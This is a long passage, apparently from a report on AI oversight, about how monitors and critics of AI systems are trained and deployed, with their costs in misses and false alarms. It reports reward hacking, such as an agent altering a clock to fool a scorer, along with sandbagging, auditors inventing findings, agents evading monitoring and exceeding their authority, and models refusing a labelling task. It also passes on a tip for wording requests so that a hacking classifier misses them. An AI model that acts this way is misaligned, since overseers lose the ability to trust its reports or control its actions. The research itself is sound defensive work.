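OpenAI built an early monitor of this kind, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe. CriticGPT was a model of the GPT-4 family, now long outdated. It read code that ChatGPT had written, quoted the lines it objected to and commented on each. Its training had three steps:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
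2. The same contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
3. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT trained to score well with the reward model.

This is an agreement reward, because the critic is rewarded for pleasing human raters. But the planted bugs gave the raters something specific to look for. When the researchers left out the bugs, the raters agreed with one another less and the resulting critics were much worse.

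CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. OpenAI also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, mostly on tasks other than coding. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people checked the answer using its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In the rest, the critique was wrong or the problem was too minor to matter much.

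The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to include the real bug and the likelier it was to include an invented one. The same was true across models: those that invented more bugs also caught more. A search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search let OpenAI choose a point on this trade-off without retraining:

1. Force the critic to begin a comment by quoting some part of the code, and sample four versions.
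2. Keep the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. Force each of these to quote another passage and comment on it, again in four versions, and repeat until there have been four rounds.
4. From the 28 critiques this produces, pick the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + L × number of quoted passages

The developer sets L. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The longer critique wins once L exceeds 0.2. McAleese and colleagues could vary L to cover the whole range of trade-offs, but they did not know which value would be best for training ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting of L, catching about as many bugs and inventing fewer.

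### Anthropic's trained auditors

CriticGPT's raters could look at the code, but an auditor that interviews another model produces much of its own evidence, which gives it more room to mislead whoever grades it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained such an auditor at Anthropic from Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. The auditor questions a target model over many turns and looks for concerning or unintended behaviour, as automated auditors already do before developers release a model.

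Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that graded each investigation in isolation. One scored how concerning the findings were, with ordinary production models as targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward, used on targets with a hidden behaviour planted in their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). Both failed because the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established.

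Rewarding a monitor for expressing concern is the crudest way to reward finding problems. The flagging threshold predicts the result: with no penalty for false alarms, the monitor does best by flagging everything. The failure of the yes-or-no reward is more instructive, because every target there did have something to find, yet the auditor was dishonest about how it had reached its conclusion.

They then switched to comparisons, in which a judge read two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and the reward depended on which was better. This proved more robust. One plausible reason is that an auditor can raise an absolute score by making almost any target look sinister, but gains much less from doing so when the judge can compare its account with a rival's account of the same target.

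Comparisons did not solve the problem of false alarms, though. If every target has a planted behaviour, an auditor never sees a case where it should report finding nothing. Rosu and Wang therefore mixed in targets without planted behaviours and found that this was necessary to keep false alarms low. In their best run, these targets made up half of each training batch. Over three passes through the training data, the auditor's audit quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a much larger Anthropic model. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6.

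Its realism score, which measures how much an investigation resembles ordinary use, rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's score of 13.1. The researchers did not reward realism separately. Both figures are still much lower than the other scores. Low realism matters because a target that recognises an audit may behave better than usual.

Rosu and Wang had a model summarise the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then sorted the summaries into groups. The best auditor had learned to run controlled experiments. It varied the scenario and the framing, treated each reply as a data point and mapped how the target reasoned, without pressing it to confess. The yes-or-no reward produced aggressive, manipulative questioning, and the reward for concerning findings produced failed investigations and forced confessions.

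The trained auditor also did well on AuditBench, a harder set of targets whose hidden behaviours come from fine-tuning (further training) rather than a prompt. This is good evidence that it learned more than how to spot a suspicious system prompt. But people planted those behaviours too, so the result is weaker evidence that the auditor would find problems nobody has thought of.

### What the mix of cases teaches

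If the training data contains few problems, a monitor can score well by passing everything. But researchers usually fill monitors' training sets mostly with problems, to give the monitor examples to learn from.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to judge solutions to competitive programming problems, which it could test by writing and running its own tests before giving a verdict. About 85% of the training programs were wrong. In a trial run that rewarded only the right verdict, the reward climbed steadily while accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one. It had evidently learned that "wrong" was usually the right answer and that running tests was unnecessary. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports similar exploitation in a verifier for mathematics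 when about 75% of the training answers were wrong, and found that training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers fixed it.

The reward need not mention verdicts at all for a model to learn that something is always broken. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, studied models that repair programs and earn a reward when the repaired program passes its tests. Every program in training had a bug. The researchers then asked the models to fix programs that were already correct, and counted how often they left the code alone:

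| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on passing tests | Trained on passing tests and precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

The last column shows a remedy that uses no correct programs. Besides passing the tests, the model earned credit for changing only the lines that needed it. Suppose a model fixes a one-line bug by changing three lines, only one of which mattered. Its precision is 1/3, and for a program that passes, Zhan and colleagues turn precision into a score with

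2 × precision / (1 + precision)

This gives a score of 0.5. The score counts for a third of the reward and passing the tests for two thirds, so the sloppy fix gets a reward of about 0.83 and the exact fix gets 1. Models that learned to make narrower edits to broken programs also changed correct programs less. The equivalent for a monitor would be a penalty for each unnecessary complaint about a case that does contain a problem.

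The remedy is only partial, since even the trained models changed about half of the correct programs. The request to fix the code no doubt contributed to this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, left 48% of the correct programs unchanged.

### Certificates as a condition for reward

Deng and colleagues cured Arbiter of guessing by making it prove its accusations. To call a program wrong, Arbiter had to submit a short script that generates an input on which the program fails. This is a certificate in the sense of the earlier leap-year example, and software can check it without understanding Arbiter's explanation. The reward came in instalments:

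| What Arbiter achieves on a wrong program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| The script produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| Arbiter names the right kind of failure | 0.05 |

The small rewards gave Arbiter some credit early in training for coming close, but claiming that a program was wrong without a working counterexample could earn only about a fifth of the total reward. No single example can prove a program correct in the same way, so Arbiter earned the full reward of 1 for passing a correct program without giving evidence.

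Training with this reward let Arbiter break 62.7% of wrong programs, up from 40.6%. On a benchmark where a third of the programs were correct, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

Certificates also help when a monitor finds a real fault in a supposedly clean case, which would lose it points in training with planted problems. Deng and colleagues gave a bonus of 0.10 for a valid counterexample to a program that the official tests had accepted, and Arbiter found a few. One contest solution with full marks sorted cows into groups and then ran a loop whose length was the square of each group's size. Arbiter's counterexample put all 200,000 cows in the same group, so the program attempted 40 billion steps and ran out of time.

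The certificate is stronger evidence for the verdict than for the explanation. The reward ignored the accuracy of Arbiter's explanations. Three programmers read 400 of them and judged 83% correct. Of the 65 they judged incorrect, 37 claimed, without valid proof, that a program with full marks had a bug. Among explanations that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the rest. Requiring a working counterexample therefore removes most of the bad accusations, but also more than a quarter of the good ones.

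Many faults leave no evidence that a machine can check. For example, no test fails when an agent exceeds the spirit of its permissions or when a written proof has a gap. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a verifier that graded mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and received more reward the closer its grade was to an expert's. Given a bad proof, the verifier could assign the correct low grade, justify it with flaws that did not exist, and still receive the full reward.

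Shao and colleagues instead used a second model to read the verifier's report and judge whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the grade. They multiplied this model's score by the score for the grade's accuracy, so a correct grade with invented reasons received no reward. The second model's average quality score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier was trained to score well with that same model, so some of the gain may come from learning what the model rates highly rather than from writing better reports. Shao and colleagues argue that a model can do this checking because confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one. They later let the two models label new proofs without people, and report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

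### When passing pays better than looking

Requiring proof makes it harder for a monitor to be rewarded for a flag, so it may flag less. How much less depends on the reward for passing a case.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on another model's answers to mathematics problems, which the other model then revised. Rewarding the critic whenever the revised answer was right made it too timid, since it could earn the reward on every answer that was already right by advising no change. Giving it a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, and only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, made it too aggressive, and it led the other model to abandon more correct answers. Rewarding the critic first for correctly judging whether answers were right, and later adding the reward for useful advice, avoided both problems. With a model of 3 billion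 parameters on a standard mathematics test, 82.8% of the critic's judgments were then correct, compared with 65% to 69% for critics trained only on the results of their advice.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out where the balance tips. A small model reads a Python function and gives one of two verdicts:

- "Correct" earns b, whether or not the function has a bug.
- "Buggy" earns r if the model supplies an input on which the function really fails, and otherwise earns nothing.

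Paying b on buggy programs looks like a mistake, and in this experiment the researchers could have avoided it by running the tests they had. They chose not to, so that each buggy program would stand in for one whose fault the available tests miss. A principal that rewards its monitor for every pass nobody has overturned is in the same position. (Arbiter's trainers had reference verdicts, so a wrong pass normally earned it nothing.)

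Let p be the model's chance of producing a working counterexample when it tries on a buggy program. Passing the program earns b for certain, and trying earns pr on average. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If k of n answers pass the program and the others attempt a proof, the group's expected average is

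(k·b + (n − k)·pr) / n

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives

advantage of passing: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

advantage of attempting a proof: (k/n) × (pr − b)

Whatever the mixture, training favours proofs when pr is larger than b and favours passing when it is smaller. So the baseline prediction is that the model keeps flagging buggy programs if

pr/b > 1

One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter programming model, had a p of 0.735 before this training. If the reward for an unchecked pass, b, is 0.3, the reward for a proven bug, r, has to exceed 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. A principal that set r at 0.35 would therefore be teaching the monitor to let bugs through, even though the reward for a proven bug would be larger than the reward for an unchecked pass.

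### The pull of the correct programs

The baseline leaves out the correct programs, which made up half of the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer and a flag can't earn anything, so training pushes the model towards passing. The same weights produce every verdict, and some of that push carries over to the buggy programs. To a first approximation, Bottman and Oblomkov show, a training step makes the model more willing to flag buggy programs when

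p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × (undecided correct programs) / (undecided buggy programs)

Here p̃ is the success rate p, weighted towards programs on which the model's verdict varies. A program's weight is greatest when the model gives each verdict half of the time, and falls to zero when it always gives the same one. The factor s measures how far training on correct programs shifts the verdicts on buggy ones. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if the verdicts on all programs shift together.

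At the start of training, s was close to 1 and the model was about equally undecided on both kinds of program, so κ was about 1. In terms of the plain success rate, pr/b had to be near 2.1 for flagging to increase from the first step. This is close to the threshold for a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of program apart. Such a model would receive an average reward of pr/2 by flagging everything and b by passing everything, so flagging would give more reward only if pr/b were above 2.

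The correct programs settle as training goes on. Once the model reliably passes them they exert no more pull, κ shrinks and the condition returns to the baseline. A ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore produce a slump followed by a recovery. The results for the programming model fit this fairly well:

| pr/b | Reward for a proven bug (b = 0.3) | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs passed |
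|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.51 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 93% | 45% |

Too large a reward for flagging also caused false alarms. At a ratio of 3, the model wrongly called 55% of correct programs buggy, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, did so for 48%. Neither model had ever been rewarded for these false flags, and each one meant missing the 0.3 reward for a pass. The same carry-over was the cause, but in reverse. A large reward for flagging buggy programs makes the model more likely to flag any program, and this effect can outweigh what it learns from the correct ones. Based on the measured overlap, the ratio had to stay below about 2.2 to prevent this, barely above the 2.1 needed for flagging to rise from the start.

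Averaging the last two columns gives the accuracy on an equal mix of programs, which is 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. A principal that looked only at the share of bugs caught would have preferred the monitor trained at a ratio of 3, which is the least accurate of the three.

The researchers also trained the programming model on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of 1.25. With no correct programs to discourage flagging, the slump disappeared and the model soon flagged every buggy program. By the thirtieth step, it also flagged every correct program. This result shows most clearly why Anthropic's auditors needed targets with no faults.

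Penalizing misses has similar side effects. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 whenever Arbiter passed a wrong program. On the harder programs in their benchmark, 81% of the programs Arbiter passed were correct, up from 78%, but it passed 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

A single reward may also suit some problems and not others. Suppose a monitor can prove 70% of ordinary bugs but only 20% of deliberate sabotage. For sabotage alone, r must be more than five times b. For ordinary bugs, that reward gives a ratio of 3.5, far above the ceiling that Bottman and Oblomkov measured. A lower reward would not necessarily make the monitor ignore sabotage, because verdicts on different programs tend to change together, but an average success rate could easily hide the difference between the two kinds of problem.

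### Paying generously, then cutting

The success rate p can rise during training, because rewarding working counterexamples teaches the model to write better ones. When pr is just below the threshold b, the model attempts fewer counterexamples because passing earns more reward on average, but the attempts it still makes succeed more often. This is the race in the paper's title. If pr exceeds b before the model stops attempting counterexamples, flagging recovers.

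Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mostly on logic puzzles in which the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Answering "it follows" without a valid proof earned b. Answering "it doesn't follow" earned r if the model correctly listed everything that does follow. At a ratio of 0.95, the share of conclusions correctly rejected as not following dropped sharply in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1.

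As a control, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that paid r at random, initially as often on average as the check did. All four lottery runs collapsed to almost nothing. The check therefore prevents undeserved payments and also makes the monitor better at its job.

This suggests a schedule:

1. Pay generously for proven problems at first, with pr/b well above 1, and keep checking the proofs.
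2. Measure the model's success rate again as it improves.
3. Cut the reward once the new success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1 at the lower reward.

On the harder puzzles, a preliminary round of training that rewarded only valid proofs raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers then set r at about 1.39 times b. Multiplying 1.39 by the success rate gives a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Three runs that started from the improved model ended up rejecting 78% to 82% of underivable conclusions, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used this reward from the beginning.

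They did not try the schedule on code, where it would be riskier. On the easier puzzles, they could use a reward ratio of 3 in the generous phase with hardly any false alarms, partly because a proven "it follows" earned a full point there. On code, the same ratio led both models to flag about half of the correct programs as wrong. A developer would first have to measure the highest ratio that doesn't cause too many false alarms on its own task, and then stay below it.

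The models were all small (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters), and each code result comes from a single run. The threshold also depends on the training method. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which moves the threshold, so the researchers avoided this division. Still, they tried the basic comparison in seven settings, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

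The internal activations of the collapsed models still distinguished the cases. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the activations of the model used for the easier puzzles. In ten collapsed versions of that model, the same classifier still ranked a derivable conclusion above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, though the model labeled nearly every conclusion derivable. A principal that found such a signal in a monitor might suspect it of covering for the monitored system, when the monitor had only learned that passing earned more reward.

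### A critic that keeps learning

A monitor that trains well against today's systems may fall behind as they change. *RLAC* (2025) tests this by training a critic and a generator together, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their solver and auditor. The generator writes a program or a short biography. The critic names one likely fault, such as an input the program will mishandle or a false date, and an outside validator checks it. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

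In one comparison, the researchers froze the critic while the generator kept learning. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because its tests had become small variations on earlier ones and the generator had learned to pass them. The share stayed above 39% for the critic that kept learning. The generator trained with that critic solved 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic and 91.5% before training. The difference between the two critics' results is only two of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the falling detection rate is better evidence that a fixed critic becomes less effective as the generator learns.

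The results for biographies were more mixed. With the frozen critic, 82.5% of the generator's claims were accurate, slightly more than the 81.7% with the learning critic. But the generator achieved this partly by claiming less, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training. A monitored system can avoid objections by leaving out whatever a monitor might object to, much as Agarwal and colleagues' solver learned to decline problems.

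The validator was essential. When the researchers replaced its rulings with random ones, accuracy ended slightly below where it had started. The validator also had to reject many false accusations. Late in training, about 60% of the facts that the learning critic flagged as suspicious were true, compared with about 81% for the frozen critic. Training discouraged false accusations by giving the critic no reward for them and using them as examples of what to avoid. But the critic had to flag a fact in every biography, and errors became rarer as the generator improved.

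## What false alarms cost

As the monitored system improves, a larger share of the monitor's flags are false, even if the monitor itself makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain a problem, and has 80% recall:

| False-alarm rate | Problems caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
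| 0.1% | 800 | 99 | 89% |

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but here it applies to 99 times as many transcripts as the recall does. With base rate b, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

If only 0.1% of transcripts contain a problem, precision in the first row falls to 1.6%.

A monitor that misses more problems can therefore help reviewers find more of them, if it also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 flags. If they pick them at random from the 5,750 in the first row, they will find about 139 problems. A monitor with only 50% recall but a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises 599 flags, so reviewers can read them all and find 500 problems.

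A base rate of about 1% is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that AI judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 real coding transcripts. Monitor evasion here means that an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. The true figure could be lower, because a judge with a 1.9% false-alarm rate would flag the same share of transcripts even if no agent had done anything wrong.

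Large developers need false-alarm rates far below 5%. According to the news site AINews, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding transcripts in about five months and sent people roughly 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is at most one alert per 10,000 transcripts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ten million transcripts would have produced about half a million false alarms.

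### AI auditors on METR's labelled transcripts

METR (2025) published MALT to measure how well monitors perform. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People checked 2,690 by hand, found 1,014 harmless, and labelled the other 1,676 with behaviour that could distort an evaluation, mainly reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The 103 examples of reward hacking arose naturally. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model edit the instructions out of Claude's reasoning.

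METR warns against reading the proportions in MALT as base rates, because they reflect what METR searched for and elicited. On the hand-checked transcripts, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would be correct in about 96% of its flags. If 1% of transcripts contained a problem, the same monitor would be correct in 14% of its flags.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Some misses were glaring, such as one in which an agent asked to make a program run faster altered the clock so that the scorer would record a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Monitors seldom gave scores between the extremes, so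 a principal has little room to adjust the flagging threshold.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. A year of progress in AI had evidently made reward hacking easier to catch but had hardly helped with sandbagging. METR's experiments suggest a reason. Hiding the agent's reasoning made monitors worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because cheating shows up in the code while a deliberately weak effort can look like an honest one. Hall and Thompson also tried Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts.

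Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors don't look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of prevalence can tolerate false alarms because a principal that knows the error rates can subtract them:

true share = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

In the opening example, the monitor flags 5.75% of transcripts at a 5% false-alarm rate. The formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is the true share, even though nobody has worked out which flags are real. When problems are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on knowing the false-alarm rate, F. If the principal believes F is 4% when it is really 5%, it will estimate that 2.3% of transcripts contain a problem, more than twice the true share.

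### OpenAI's code reviewer

When the principal does need to act on individual flags, it has to decide how many false ones to accept. OpenAI has trained a version of its coding agent, Codex, to review proposed code changes. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, so that developers would trust the reviewer's comments. Developers will bypass a slow or noisy tool, and it can't catch problems if nobody uses it.

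They want a comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes. Let p be the chance that the comment is right, S what it saves if it is right, V the cost of checking it and A the further damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit is

p·S − V − (1 − p)·A

which is positive when

p > (V + A) / (S + A)

Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment about a bug that would waste ten hours later is worth making if it has more than an 18% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only half an hour, the required chance is above 100%, so the reviewer should keep quiet even if it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. The flagging threshold in the first section never rules out a flag that is certain to be right, because it leaves out the time spent checking *correct* flags.

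An hour is a realistic figure for checking. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same work, Trębacz said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and only found that the reviewer was right after an hour of digging.

Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure is 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. These figures don't measure precision, because an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and they don't count the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz also warned that people had started to rely on the reviewer and might assume that code it approved was safe. A reputation for precision can therefore cause missed bugs to do more harm.

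OpenAI reverses these priorities for the automated checks it uses to train models to write code. It tries to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts false alarms, because no developer has to read them. But a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may write overly cautious or stylised code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer that developers see as a separate training task.

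A better-equipped monitor can avoid some of the trade-off. When the researchers let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Giving the trained reviewer more compute mostly reduced false alarms and improved its calibration.

### When a flag stops the agent

A comment on code only informs its author. Codex can also run in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, and until April 2026 many actions outside those limits had to wait for a person's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a replacement in which a second model approves or denies each such action. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions:

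- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

The older arrangement would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3.

OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate as such, but Auto-review denied 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved. Some of those denials may have been right, because users sometimes approve things carelessly. Its recall on three artificial tests was higher than many monitors achieve on MALT:

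| Test | Share denied |
|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions trick the agent into running hostile code, leaking secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), where denying any one action in a transcript counts | 96.1% |

Judging by the two OpenAI systems, how certain a monitor should be before raising a flag seems to depend at least as much on who has to deal with the flag as on whether it blocks an action or only informs. A doubtful code comment can take up an hour of a developer's time, whereas a doubtful denial usually makes the agent try something else. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a denied agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. A block is much more disruptive when there is no alternative path or the action is urgent, and a flag that pauses the agent until somebody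 responds takes up both the agent's time and a person's attention.

Anthropic uses a similar system for its coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the value of a cheap second check. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, first answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the model looks again, this time reasoning before it decides:

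| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The middle column is based on only 52 real cases. If the figures are right and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second check prevents about 810 false alarms and adds about one miss for every 10,000 actions. It is worth having unless a miss is more than roughly 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

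False alarms become more disruptive as they accumulate, because Claude Code hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. With the fast filter alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty denials after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with 5,000 with the second check. If each false alarm led only to a minute's retry, the second check might look like a mistake, since 780 false alarms would take up 13 hours and deleting a production database could easily waste more time than that. Anthropic says false alarms are survivable because each one leads to a single retry, but this is true only while they are rare.

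What the monitor reads also affects the balance between misses and false alarms. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before the check so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving an action. This is a sensible precaution, given how readily METR's reviewers adopted the agents' point of view. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

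Error rates like these don't carry over reliably to other situations. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 scenarios that varied in, among other things, how many objects a command could affect and how risky the environment was. In that test, auto mode blocked 19.8% of acceptable actions and missed 81% of those that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without checking, such as edits inside the project, but it still missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions of the kind it does check.

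### Reviewers who stop looking

The calculations so far assume that people examine every flag with equal care. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence that they don't. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, most of which are probably for harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to whatever they are shown.

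Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. At some point in each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught it only 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

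Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The study also didn't vary the share of harmless requests, so it can't separate a loss of trust from ordinary tiredness. Still, a person who has just approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and the decline is what we would see if people acted on that expectation.

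People also rearrange their work to avoid the flags. Trębacz and colleagues found that the old approval requests led some Codex users to switch off the sandbox entirely. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. In these cases, frequent approval requests provided less protection than fewer requests would have.

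Developers may react even faster when false alarms block their work. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, that OpenAI changed Auto-review's instructions on 9 July 2026 and restored the old version four days later, after Auto-review had treated routine uploads to private code repositories as data theft. Vaughan also advises developers to avoid words that trigger a separate OpenAI classifier for hacking, for example by writing "credential-leak issue" instead of "token exfiltration vulnerability". If honest users adopt that habit, their requests become harder to distinguish from those of people with something to hide.

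### When a rare disaster justifies them

A principal that fears a disaster may still want the extra flags. Lowering the threshold of the monitor that reads 100,000 transcripts might raise its recall from 80% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. It would then catch 150 more problems and raise 14,850 more false alarms, so reviewers would read 100 extra flags for each extra catch. At half an hour per flag, that takes 50 hours. The lower threshold is worthwhile if catching one more problem is worth more than 50 hours of a reviewer's time, which is fairly little time to spend on catching a serious security breach.

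Now suppose the problem is catastrophic sabotage that occurs in only one transcript in 100,000. With the same change in the error rates, catching one more case takes about 100,000 extra readings, or 50,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the change breaks even if each miss causes $5 million of harm. Only about one flag in 21,000 would be a real problem, but a principal that expected each miss to cause $1 billion of harm would be right to make the change.

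This is a strong argument against judging a monitor by its precision alone, but it relies on reviewers recognising real problems. If their attention faded as the testers' did, and they recognised only 5% of the real cases, the break-even would rise from $5 million to $100 million. A second automated check could spare them most of the reading, as it does in Claude Code, if it doesn't discard the catastrophic cases along with the false alarms. The argument also relies on the extra flags including more real sabotage, which they may not if training has taught the monitor to invent problems.

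Telling a monitor how costly a miss would be, and letting it adjust, can distort its probability estimates. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kudum and colleagues asked four AI reviewers for the probability that a proposed code change would fail, and varied only what the instructions said about costs. If accepting a bad change costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, the reviewer should reject anything with more than about a 9% chance of failing (1/11, by the flagging threshold), but its estimate of that chance should not depend on the costs. Yet three of the four reviewers shifted their average estimate by 7 to 10 percentage points when the stated costs changed.

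Kudum and colleagues recommend asking the monitor for the probability without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in ordinary software. This suits a monitor trained with a proper scoring rule.

At the ten-to-one cost ratio, however, even the recommended arrangement rejected every change. It combined each reviewer with a second monitor that caught 54.5% of the bad changes and passed 65% of the good ones. If half of the changes were bad, a change that the second monitor passed would still have a 41% chance of being bad, far above the 9% limit. Rejecting every change was correct given such weak evidence, but a principal could do that without a monitor.

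With a better monitor, a miss only has to be worse before this result applies. In the opening example, the monitor passes 94,250 transcripts at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 200 of them, or about one in 471, contain a problem. If a miss is more than 471 times as bad as having to read a transcript, the principal should read those transcripts too, and the flags only help it decide which to read first.
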